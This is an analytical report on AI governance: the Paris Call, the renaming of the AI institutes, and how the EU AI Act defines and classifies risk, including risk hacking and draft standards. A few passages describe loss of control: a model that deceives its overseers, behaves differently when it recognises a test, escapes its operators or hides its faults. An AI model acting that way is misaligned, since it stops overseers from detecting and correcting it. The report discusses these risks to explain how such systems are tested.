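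Loss of control was named again in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron announced on 9 November 2026 after a video meeting. Its signatories agreed to test advanced models for loss of control and for malicious use, especially in cyberattacks and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promised mechanisms for interrupting their models. The French presidency's announcement gave neither a timetable nor penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted.

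Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Call, which remains open to others. The British and Japanese prime ministers and the US Treasury secretary took part, but Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) does not list their countries among the signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

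### Safety, security and languages with one word for both

Engineers use "safety" for harm that nobody intends and "security" for harm that an adversary causes. The two need different measurements. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in reply to one in a million ordinary customer questions. At a million questions a day, it fails about once a day, and an engineer using Guide 51 can combine that probability with the severity of the harm. But attackers do not ask questions at random. Once they find a wording that works, their chance of success is close to 100%, and they can publish the wording for others.

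A safety test therefore estimates an average over normal use, while a security test looks for the worst result that an adversary with a given amount of skill, time and money can obtain. The formal definition of robustness also describes the worst case, although engineers use it even when there is no attacker.

Loss of control does not fit neatly under either "safety" or "security". If a model deceives the people who oversee it, no person intended the harm, so it is a safety problem. But testers cannot treat the deception as a random fault, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. They have to borrow security methods and look for the worst case, treating the model itself as the adversary.

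The Chinese word *ānquán* covers both safety and security, and also has a political sense. China's 2024 technical requirements for the *ānquán* of generative AI services cover output that violates "core socialist values" as well as discriminatory output. A Chinese official could keep a promise to test AI for *ānquán* partly by checking for forbidden political content. A British official who signed the English version of that promise might be thinking of a model that escapes its operators, and neither would be misreading the text.

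The distinction between safety and security is easily lost in translation. In the Paris Call's title, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color translated "safety and security" with the single Spanish word *seguridad*, and the Arabic news site Arab48 used only *salāma*, which means safety. In Turkish, Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) kept two words, *emniyet* and *güvenlik*. The English version of Libnanews' report turned Japan's AI Safety Institute into an "Institute of Security". News reports have no legal force, but officials who translate a joint text for their own ministers face the same problem.

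### The institutes change their names

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States soon followed. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but Kyle said its work would not otherwise change. Birtwistle objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope.

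The name fits this exclusion, since a hiring program that marks down women involves no adversary. By the same logic, the institute should have dropped accidental loss of control, but it did not. In a letter to the prime minister in November 2026, it warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. It also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. An outsider can learn little from the new name about which kinds of failure the institute studies.

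In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He wanted the center to test models, help American companies and guard against burdensome foreign rules. The center describes its subject as "demonstrable risks", according to *Who is Arvind Raman?* in the Financial Express. That phrase fits dangers that a laboratory can already reproduce, such as a model's help with a toxic chemical, better than dangers that would come only from more capable systems.

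By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these models matches the Seoul ministers' idea of measuring risk before mitigation, although the center's publicity uses the term "national security" rather than "severe risks".

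One of its newer tests, developed with the company Scale AI, contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually still answered questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

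These figures do not directly measure what evaluators call uplift, the difference between what a person can do with a model and without it. A model could answer 67% of the questions correctly and still give a chemist no uplift if the answers are in any textbook. Measuring uplift directly requires comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it. In November 2026 the center asked for public comment on a draft about such evaluations, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

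The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents other than statutes. He argued that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Under the order, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in less than two years.

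Researchers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A foreign scientist could easily think NIST's draft is about such systems, but it covers the help people get from today's models. Some agencies still write "AI". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page the agency has since retitled, lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The order also asked for a proposed legal definition within 60 days, so Congress may have to decide whether the two terms mean the same thing.

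The American consortium of companies and universities that advises on testing also dropped "Safety" from its name. But one of its six new task groups deals with the bias and limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The British institute had already excluded bias from its work.

### Softer words and weaker promises

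Defenders of the softer declarations can point to the G20, which kept democracies and authoritarian states in one process through a pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, reports an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 that found no language of competition, race or rivalry where they dealt with AI governance. Turobov considers this choice deliberate and credits it with protecting cooperation on AI from other disputes. But a study of wording cannot establish that any government acted differently because of the wording.

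Critics argue that governments gave up the one commitment that mattered when they let the Seoul thresholds lapse. Testers in two countries could reach the same verdict on a model if they shared a threshold, but now each government or company sets its own. The critics are right that this is a loss, though governments at Seoul had stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals. For people who worry mainly about biased decisions, the Paris statement's wider agenda was not a retreat.

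Commitments seem to put governments off more than alarming language does. The Bletchley declaration had the most alarming language, yet the US and China both accepted it, probably because it required so little of them. China stayed out when ministers in Seoul planned to set risk thresholds, and only six governments have signed the more detailed Paris Call. About 60 countries signed the mild Paris statement, but two important ones, the US and the UK, did not. This evidence is thin, because the hosts invited different governments and the US changed presidents between Seoul and Paris. But it gives little reason to think that governments had to drop "catastrophic" to keep China.

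### The Manchester Compact

Britain now wants a broad agreement that also names loss of control. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 summit that Britain will host on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four aims so far. People should be able to get AI to do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

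The first aim combines three technical problems that differ greatly in difficulty. An engineer can test whether operators are able to stop a system, as with the OECD's clause on overriding AI. Noticing that something is wrong is harder if the system hides it. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a very capable system will do what people want, and the AI Security Institute said something close to this in its letter to Burnham. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may show which of the three problems the Compact would cover.

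G20 leaders normally act by consensus, although in November 2025 they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg that the United States boycotted. Trump has already rejected international guardrails. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

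## The EU AI Act's formula for risk

The summit declarations could leave risk undefined because they are not binding. The EU's AI Act binds companies, and Article 3(2) defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the ...". This is nearly the definition engineers know from Guide 51, but Guide 51 applies it to injuries and damage, while the Act also applies it to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. There is no agreed unit for harm to a right, whereas injuries can be counted and compared.

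The formula matters when someone has to assess the risk of a particular system or use. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mostly by lists, without measuring their risk. The provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must then estimate the system's risks, reduce them and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. A provider can also argue that a system on the list of uses poses no significant risk, to avoid the heavier duties. If the Commission wants to add a use to the list, it must compare its risk with the risks of the uses already listed. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that between its 2021 impact assessment and its 2025 guidelines the Commission presented no method for any of these assessments.

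### From product safety to fundamental rights

The Commission's 2021 proposal used the word "risk" without defining it. The European Parliament added a definition in its June 2023 amendments. It also defined "significant risk" by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by whether it could affect one person, many people or a particular group. The final Act kept the definition of "risk" but dropped that of "significant risk". Providers who want to keep their systems out of the high-risk category must still meet a test based on "significant risk", for which the Act gives some conditions that point to its absence but no general criterion.

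Parliament took the wording from product law. The General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 defines risk in almost the same words. The AI Act is one of 26 EU laws, covering products such as machinery, toys and medical devices, that share a structure called the New Legislative Framework. Legislators write broad safety requirements, engineers work out the details in technical standards, and manufacturers show that they meet the requirements before selling their products. In a 2024 presentation, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, the European Commission stated that the Act's definition matches Guide 51 and contrasted it with the definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty".

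The Act does not define "harm" or "hazard", but the Commission's slides give them much the same meanings as Guide 51 does. These meanings work well for a toy. An inspector who suspects that a teddy bear is dangerous writes down a sequence of events that ends in an injury and estimates how likely each step is. Suppose an eye comes loose on 1 bear in 100, 1 child in 10 puts the loose eye in their mouth, and 1 in 100 of those children chokes. The probability of choking is then 1 in 100,000 per bear. The inspector can ask doctors how bad choking is and check the estimate against accident statistics.

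Even product law allows that this method may not suit every public interest. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out how national authorities grade the risk from dangerous products. Its preamble states that the criteria for other public interests, such as the environment or public security, may differ from those for health and safety. The AI Act, by contrast, uses a single formula for health, safety and rights.

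### The probability of which event?

Gasiola and colleagues find that each part of the formula (probability, severity and their combination) has several reasonable readings. They illustrate the problem with probability using a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar past days. It may also mean that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain.

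AI systems raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of harming someone each time it is used, and people use it 100,000 times a year. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one harm in a year is 1 − 0.99999^100,000, or about 63%. With a million uses a year, it is above 99.99%. A provider can truthfully report the 0.001% risk per use and a critic the near certainty of harm over a year, and the Act does not specify which period "the probability of an occurrence of harm" covers.

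For the CV-ranking program, the choice of event also determines whose risk the assessor measures. If the program wrongly rejects 6% of women, a woman who applies for one job faces a 6% risk. If she applies to 20 employers who all use programs with that error rate, and the errors are independent, her chance of at least one wrongful rejection is about 71%. But if all 20 use the same program and it always gives the same CV the same score, she has a 94% chance of fair treatment everywhere and a 6% chance that every employer wrongly rejects her. The error rate per application is 6% in both cases, but being wrongly rejected by every employer is much worse for her than being wrongly rejected by some of them.

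Harm can accumulate even when no single event seems serious. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health only slightly. An assessor who considers each post separately finds a small probability of a small harm, but may find a high risk when considering a year of posts together.

Some probabilities are hard to estimate even when the event is carefully defined. Providers may need to go through billions of user records, or trace effects that appear years later in someone's career, and small companies will struggle to pay for that. Other events, such as someone using an AI system to create a biological weapon, are so rare or so new that there are no records of them.

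### An estimate of zero

If a harm has never appeared in the data, the simplest estimate of its probability is zero. Multiplying that by any severity gives zero, so the provider can report no risk. This rewards providers for collecting little data. A provider that tests a program for screening CVs on 30 applications and finds no unfair rejections reports a rate of 0%. A more careful rival that tests a similar program on 3,000 applications and finds two unfair rejections reports 0.07%, so its product appears riskier.

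Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when providers, or the organisations that use the systems, choose whichever reading of the formula gives the lowest risk or adjust the features that assessors measure. The temptation is strong because the Act often leaves the assessment to the company that benefits from a low result.

When a harm has not been observed, statisticians have a standard way to estimate how high its true probability could be without making its absence surprising. If each use causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. A Bayesian estimate, which updates a prior belief about the probability with the data, is also above zero. If the prior treats every probability as equally likely, the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2).

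| Uses tested, with no harm seen | Observed frequency | Bayesian estimate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.10% |

Reporting the upper bound reverses the incentive. The provider who tested 30 applications has to report that the error rate could be nearly 10%, while the rival with two errors in 3,000 can report a bound of about 0.2%. To support the 1 in 100,000 figure, a provider would need about 300,000 uses without harm.

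Choosing the upper bound is still a policy decision. Gasiola and colleagues point out that it deliberately overstates the risk when data are thin, and that someone who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation could argue for the lower bound. They recommend that providers report estimates under several readings, which seems sensible because it would make it much harder for a provider to rely on one convenient number. The Act gives this practice some support by requiring providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. This prevents providers from choosing a flattering test afterwards, though they can still choose a lenient one at the start.

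The correction also assumes that the tested uses resemble real ones and that testers recognise harm when it happens. These assumptions often fail for harm to rights. A choking child is hard to miss, but a rejected applicant often has no way of noticing the harm, so 3,000 applications without a complaint may show only that nobody was in a position to complain, which the 3/*n* rule can't correct for.

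### A unit for harm to rights

Harm to a right is hard to measure partly because it may leave no trace. When a company exposes someone's data, the only effects may be that the person loses control over who knows what about them or becomes more careful about what they say. The size of the harm also depends on whose view one takes, even for tangible things. A house has a market price, but its owner may value it far more highly. And when a system affects millions of people, the assessor has to find out how many of them suffered each kind of harm.

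Severity also depends on who is harmed. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes assessing scenarios in which a hazard meets a person or group with particular vulnerabilities. If a program wrongly stops a welfare payment, a claimant with savings is inconvenienced for a month, but one without savings may lose their home. The paper favors such scenarios over classifying systems by their intended use, because that classification may settle in advance how to balance the rights and interests involved.

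Money is the usual common unit, and it works for some rights. Courts routinely put a price on damaged property, and they have awarded damages for harm to life, bodily integrity and data protection. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to a country outside the EU. But compensating one claimant doesn't set an exchange rate between harms. The court never suggested that 10,000 such transfers would weigh as much as €4 million of property damage. Freedom of expression and the rule of law have no such price. The Commission conceded in its 2021 impact assessment that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

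Some legal scholars go further and regard the whole exercise as a mistake. Yeung and Bygrave, whom Gasiola and colleagues cite, understand fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. Such boundaries are not meant to be weighed against benefits, because a large enough convenience to a million people would then outweigh one person's right to a fair trial, which rights exist partly to prevent.

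Gasiola and colleagues reply that one can rank harms without assigning them numerical values. Judges already do so when they decide that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case. An observer can work out from many rulings which interferences courts consider graver. EU courts also have to assess how serious an interference is before deciding whether it is proportionate. Legislators made their own ranking when they put some uses of AI on the high-risk list and left others off. Other researchers have proposed rating severity as low, medium, high or very high, using factors such as the harm's gravity and duration.

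Ranking harms by severity answers only part of the objection. Suppose a benefits program delays payments in 30% of cases and wrongly accuses people of fraud in 10%, and a panel rates the delays "medium" and the accusations "high". If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the delays score 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the accusations score 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the delays are the bigger risk. If the grades count as 1, 10 and 100, the delays score 3 and the accusations score 10, so the accusations are the bigger risk, even though the panel's ranking is the same. A ranking is enough to decide which harms to examine first, but multiplying severity by probability requires knowing how much worse one harm is than another, which the sceptics say nobody knows.

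People can also use probability and severity to judge risk without calculating it. In December 2025, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, the two bodies ask organisations to deliberate on the severity and likelihood of negative impacts, if possible with the people affected. Two organisations that follow the guide could reach different conclusions about the same program, but they would at least have to explain their reasons to others.

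### Three readings of "combination"

The most familiar way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results. Economists call this the expected value, and Gasiola and colleagues call it expected risk:

Expected risk = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

Here *E* is a possible harmful event, *P*(*E*) is its probability, and *s*(*E*) is its severity. The sum runs over all the events the assessor considers.

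The other two readings consider either severity or probability first. Under a severity-first rule, the assessor sets aside every system whose worst harm falls below a severity threshold and estimates probabilities only for the rest. This saves a lot of work, because probability is often harder to estimate than severity. Under a probability-first rule, the assessor first discards systems that seldom cause harm.

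Two hypothetical systems show how much the choice matters. System A helps a hospital decide which patients to see first, and in 1 case in 10,000 it sends away someone who then suffers grave injury. An assessor gives this harm a severity of 1,000 points. System B sorts job applications and delays the reply to 1 applicant in 10, a harm the assessor scores at 10 points.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
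| Probability of harm | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Severity | 1,000 | 10 |
| Expected value | 0.1 | 1 |
| Severity-first, looking only at harms of 100 points or more | Caught | Missed |
| Probability-first, looking only at probabilities of 0.01 or more | Missed | Caught |

By expected value, system B is ten times as risky as system A, so a regulator with time to inspect only one should inspect the job application sorter. A regulator who put severity first would inspect the hospital system instead. Both could truthfully report that they had combined probability with severity, as Article 3(2) requires. The expected-value result also depends on how many points the assessor gives each harm. If the assessor had given grave injury more than 10,000 points instead of 1,000, system A would have ranked as the riskier system.

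Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly considers severity before probability. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, regardless of how likely any particular person is to suffer harm. Its list of high-risk uses contains only areas where mistakes can be severe. Probability matters later, when a provider argues that a listed system poses little risk in practice. An approach based only on expected value would put extremely severe but very unlikely harms in the lowest category, which does not fit the bans.

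They add a "balancing analysis", in which an assessor also weighs the benefits of the system's purpose, how far regulation would lower the risk, and what regulation would cost companies and authorities. This explains why the Act prohibits emotion recognition at work but makes an exception for medical and safety purposes. The intrusion is the same, but legislators thought those purposes good enough to justify it.

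This account convincingly explains how the legislators drew their categories, but it fits a provider's daily work less well. Article 9 requires the provider to estimate and evaluate all known and reasonably foreseeable risks of a high-risk system, and a provider who stopped at a severity cut-off would leave some of them without an estimate. A severity-first rule can also miss small harms that add up, like those from the social media posts, unless the assessor treats a whole year of use as a single event. The balancing analysis uses expected risk, so it needs exact severity numbers, which a ranking cannot provide. Gasiola and colleagues therefore show that lawyers and engineers can use the formula together to set priorities, but not that two competent assessors would arrive at the same level of risk.

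### The draft standard on risk management

EU product law relies on technical standards to settle such questions. CEN and CENELEC, European organisations made up of the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, are writing the standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. Once the reference of a harmonised standard is published in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show otherwise.

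Adopting an existing international standard would have been the quickest route. ISO and IEC had already published guidance on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, which builds on ISO 31000. But in a 2024 presentation, the Commission listed the definition of risk among the main points on which that guidance and a related management standard did not match the Act. It also objected that they dealt with organisations more than with products, and offered advice where the Act needed requirements. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects individuals.

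According to the JRC, standard-setters struggled to agree on new projects and their scope, which tested "the limits of decision-making processes" in their committees and delayed the work. Companies had reasons to prefer the international approach, since many already used ISO 31000 and sold the same software worldwide.

These arguments produced CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), which follows the Commission on the main point. Its introduction defines risk by two components, the probability of harm and its severity, and describes the method as based on established product-safety principles. Some of its vocabulary comes from medical device standards, including the "risk management file" for a provider's records. ISO 31000 appears in a one-page "informative" annex, meaning one that imposes no requirements. The scope clause excludes the management of risks to organisations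 themselves.

This exclusion removes an ambiguity that would have let a provider count its own legal bills as the harm. It also narrows the interests that providers must consider. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only if it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, whereas Guide 51 treats damage to property and the environment as harm in itself.

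The draft organises the work as a chain from hazards through risk scenarios and hazardous situations to harm. For the CV program, the hazard might be that it has learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The scenario is that an employer uses it to cut 1,000 applications to 100, the hazardous situation arises when a qualified woman applies, and the harm is discrimination. The provider then estimates the risk, tests the system, takes measures to control the risk and evaluates the remaining risk.

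The provider decides how much risk may remain. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. This is reasonable because the standard has to cover hospital software, exam grading and recruitment, and no single figure could suit all of them. The JRC had accepted that standards could not prescribe measures or thresholds for every system, and asked instead for clear requirements on how providers choose and justify them. Setting a number would also have been a political decision. If the committee had allowed a program to wrongly reject 2% more women than men, engineers and company representatives would have decided how much discrimination Europeans have to accept.

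Because the draft sets no number, each provider has to choose its own. Suppose that one provider accepts a gap of 1% between women and men and another accepts 5%. Both write their criterion down beforehand, test against it and keep the records. Each criterion is objective in the sense that an auditor can check whether the program met it, and an auditor who checks only that will pass both programs. The draft does require providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and two annexes offer guidance, one on interferences with fundamental rights and one on the evidence behind the criteria. But both annexes are informative, so a provider can depart from them without breaching the standard. Gasiola and colleagues warn of risk hacking in this situation, where companies choose the method of quantifying risk that constrains them.

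The draft also asks for an evaluation of the "overall residual risk", which again requires a common unit of harm that the formula in Article 3(2) doesn't provide. For example, a hospital system may leave a small risk of injury and a small risk of discrimination. To judge them together, somebody has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

### Where the draft stands

As of early December 2026, prEN 18228 is a draft. CEN-CENELEC's committee on AI finalised a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives 7 May 2026 as the start of the enquiry, the formal consultation of national members, and forecasts publication on 30 March 2027. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a public comment period in Germany from 11 September to 11 November. No company has had to defend a risk assessment under the standard yet, so there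 is no evidence of how auditors or courts will treat a lenient criterion.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional fast track for AI standards that the two organisations adopted in October 2025. If members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, the organisations skip the final vote, publish the standard and deal with the comments in the next version. If the risk standard passes this way, providers could rely on its open-ended criteria for acceptable risk while the committee is still considering objections to them.

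Approval is not guaranteed, however. The related standard on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its compliance work, failed its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. The committee revised it, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that in October it became the first AI Act standard with a reference in the Official Journal. Following it gives providers a presumption of compliance for their management procedures, but not for their risk assessment.

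Outsiders can't easily follow these decisions because work on unfinished standards is confidential. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters more for this standard than for most, because the standard governs how companies justify the amount of harm to other people's rights that they consider acceptable.

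The EU has postponed its deadlines to give the standard-setters time. An amending regulation of July 2026 moved the duties for listed uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). If the risk standard appears on the forecast date, the Commission will have about eight months to assess and list it before the first deadline.

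## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems

The formula of probability and severity matters mostly after a system has been classified as high-risk. Article 6 puts a system in that category if it belongs to certain regulated products or serves a listed use.

Providers care about the classification because compliance is expensive. Research for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply, according to *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of German start-ups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe.

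### Regulated products and listed uses

Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances. An AI system is high-risk on this basis if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a "safety component" of such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. This usually means that an independent body checks the product before it goes on sale.

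The AI Act uses the requirement for an outside check as a proxy for danger. Legislators reserve such checks for complicated or hazardous products, so the Act relies on judgments they have already made. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls this extra scrutiny the "decisive factor". Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the independent body by following harmonised standards, but doing so does not change the AI system's high-risk classification.

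Annex III lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In education, the list includes software that decides admissions, grades work or watches for cheating, but not software that draws up the timetable. Classification depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so an inspector can classify most systems from those documents.

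### An exit for listed uses

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no exemption for the uses listed in Annex III. National governments and the European Parliament both wanted one, in different forms. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the governments, proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. It was concerned that the list would otherwise include systems unlikely to do serious harm.

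In June 2023 Parliament proposed that a listed system be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider who believed its system posed no such risk would have to notify the national authority, which would have three months to object. More than a hundred civil-society groups then urged the negotiators to return to the Commission's version, because the groups did not want companies to decide for themselves whether the rules applied.

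The negotiators kept the exit but abandoned both the open test of risk and the three-month wait. Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions, all of which concern the system's task. Software for handling job applications could meet them as follows:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has finished, such as the wording of a rejection letter.
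- It detects patterns in past decisions, for example that a recruiter has begun to score applicants more harshly, and does not replace or influence the recruiter's assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work, such as translating documents.

None of these conditions sets a numerical threshold. Systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal characteristics such as performance at work, never qualify for the exemption, so a program that scores applicants remains high-risk. Requiring a person to approve the result is not enough to qualify a system either, because, the European Commission argues, human involvement does not change what the system is for.

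Before selling the system, a provider who uses the exemption must document the reasons and register the system in a public EU database. Authorities can ask for the documentation, reclassify the system, and fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules. They normally act after the product is on sale, whereas Parliament's plan would have let them object first.

### How many systems are high-risk

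In 2021 the Commission forecast that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Two German studies have found larger shares, but they counted different things.

| | Commission forecast, 2021 | appliedAI, 2023 | appliedAI Institute for Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counted | All AI applications | 106 AI systems in companies | 628 German start-ups, each by its riskiest use |
| Legal text | The Commission's proposal | Three competing drafts | The final Act, before the 2026 changes |
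| High-risk | 5–15% | 18% | 25.4% of the 559 it could classify |
| Unclear | No estimate | 40% | 69 start-ups, or 11% |

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 18% of systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and found the other 40% unclear. Depending on how the unclear cases were resolved, the high-risk share could have been as high as 58%. Most of the unclear cases were in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. Negotiators had not yet agreed on the text, so the 40% reflects the vagueness of the drafts and is weak evidence about the law that followed.

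For the later study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe collected descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI from start-ups' websites and product materials. A language model classified each use, and legal experts reviewed the results. None of the start-ups offered a prohibited system. Of the 559 that the institute could classify, 142 were high-risk, 147 only had to meet transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, and 270 were low-risk. The high-risk firms clustered in health care, transport and software for human resources.

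The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the Commission's forecast does not apply to German start-ups, but its figures do not quite support this. The institute labelled a start-up high-risk if any of its uses was, and the start-ups had about four uses each. If 7% of all uses were high-risk, well inside the Commission's range, and a start-up's uses were independent, the chance that at least one of four was high-risk would be 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%. This matches the share of start-ups that the institute labelled high-risk. A start-up's products tend to resemble each other, however, so the share of high-risk uses probably lies between 7% and 25%.

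The institute also ignored the exemption in Article 6(3) because there was no official guidance on it at the time, which would make its figure too high. The 69 unclassified firms could move the figure in either direction, from 23% if all are low-risk to 34% if all are high-risk.

Some of these firms were hard to classify because their websites left out facts that the firms would know. One sold software that tracks people's movements in video, and the reviewers could not tell whether it could also identify individuals. Others raised a question of law. For example, a platform that predicts how batteries will behave might be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure or in a regulated product, but it could be sold for either purpose or neither.

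### Where practitioners struggle

The people who build a system know more about it than a reviewer reading its website, but they may know less about the law. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025), by researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, studied 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. The researchers turned the Act's rules into a web questionnaire that asked whether the Act applied, whether the system did anything prohibited, whether product law or Annex III covered it, whether it met a condition for exemption from the high-risk category, and whether it had to meet transparency duties.

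In the first phase, 11 people each classified one of their own AI projects by video call while at least two researchers watched. The projects ranged from automatic climate control in buildings to software to detect fights in video from trains. In the second phase, 67 people used the questionnaire on their own. The researchers logged how long they spent on each question and which help buttons they clicked, then asked them about the experience.

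Users had the most trouble with the question about product law. To answer it, a developer has to know which of about 20 EU laws might cover the product and when each requires an outside check. In the second phase, 21 of the 67 users reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named this one. "Safety component" confused people partly because the Machinery Regulation defines the same term differently, so an engineer used to that regulation can apply the wrong meaning without noticing.

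Some participants made a different mistake with the prohibited practices. They considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of its intended use, which often led them to the wrong class. Safety engineers learn to look for misuse, which is useful in testing but can mislead them when they classify a system.

Users opened definitions and worked examples more than any other kind of help. Only six of the 67 users clicked to find an expert's contact details, yet users rated access to an expert as the most helpful feature. Schnitzer and colleagues think most people do not need an expert, but the rest need one badly. Half of the first-phase participants who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool on their own.

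The researchers studied what people found hard and what helped them, but did not measure how often they were right, and people can be confident and still be wrong. The company's staff also had lawyers and regulatory specialists nearby, even if the study did not let them use that expertise, so developers at a small firm may well find the questions harder.

### The Commission's draft examples

Practitioners wanted worked examples, and the Act required the Commission to provide them by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline and published draft guidelines on 19 May. Many of the examples concern safety components. A system can qualify as a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger or because its failure may endanger people or property.

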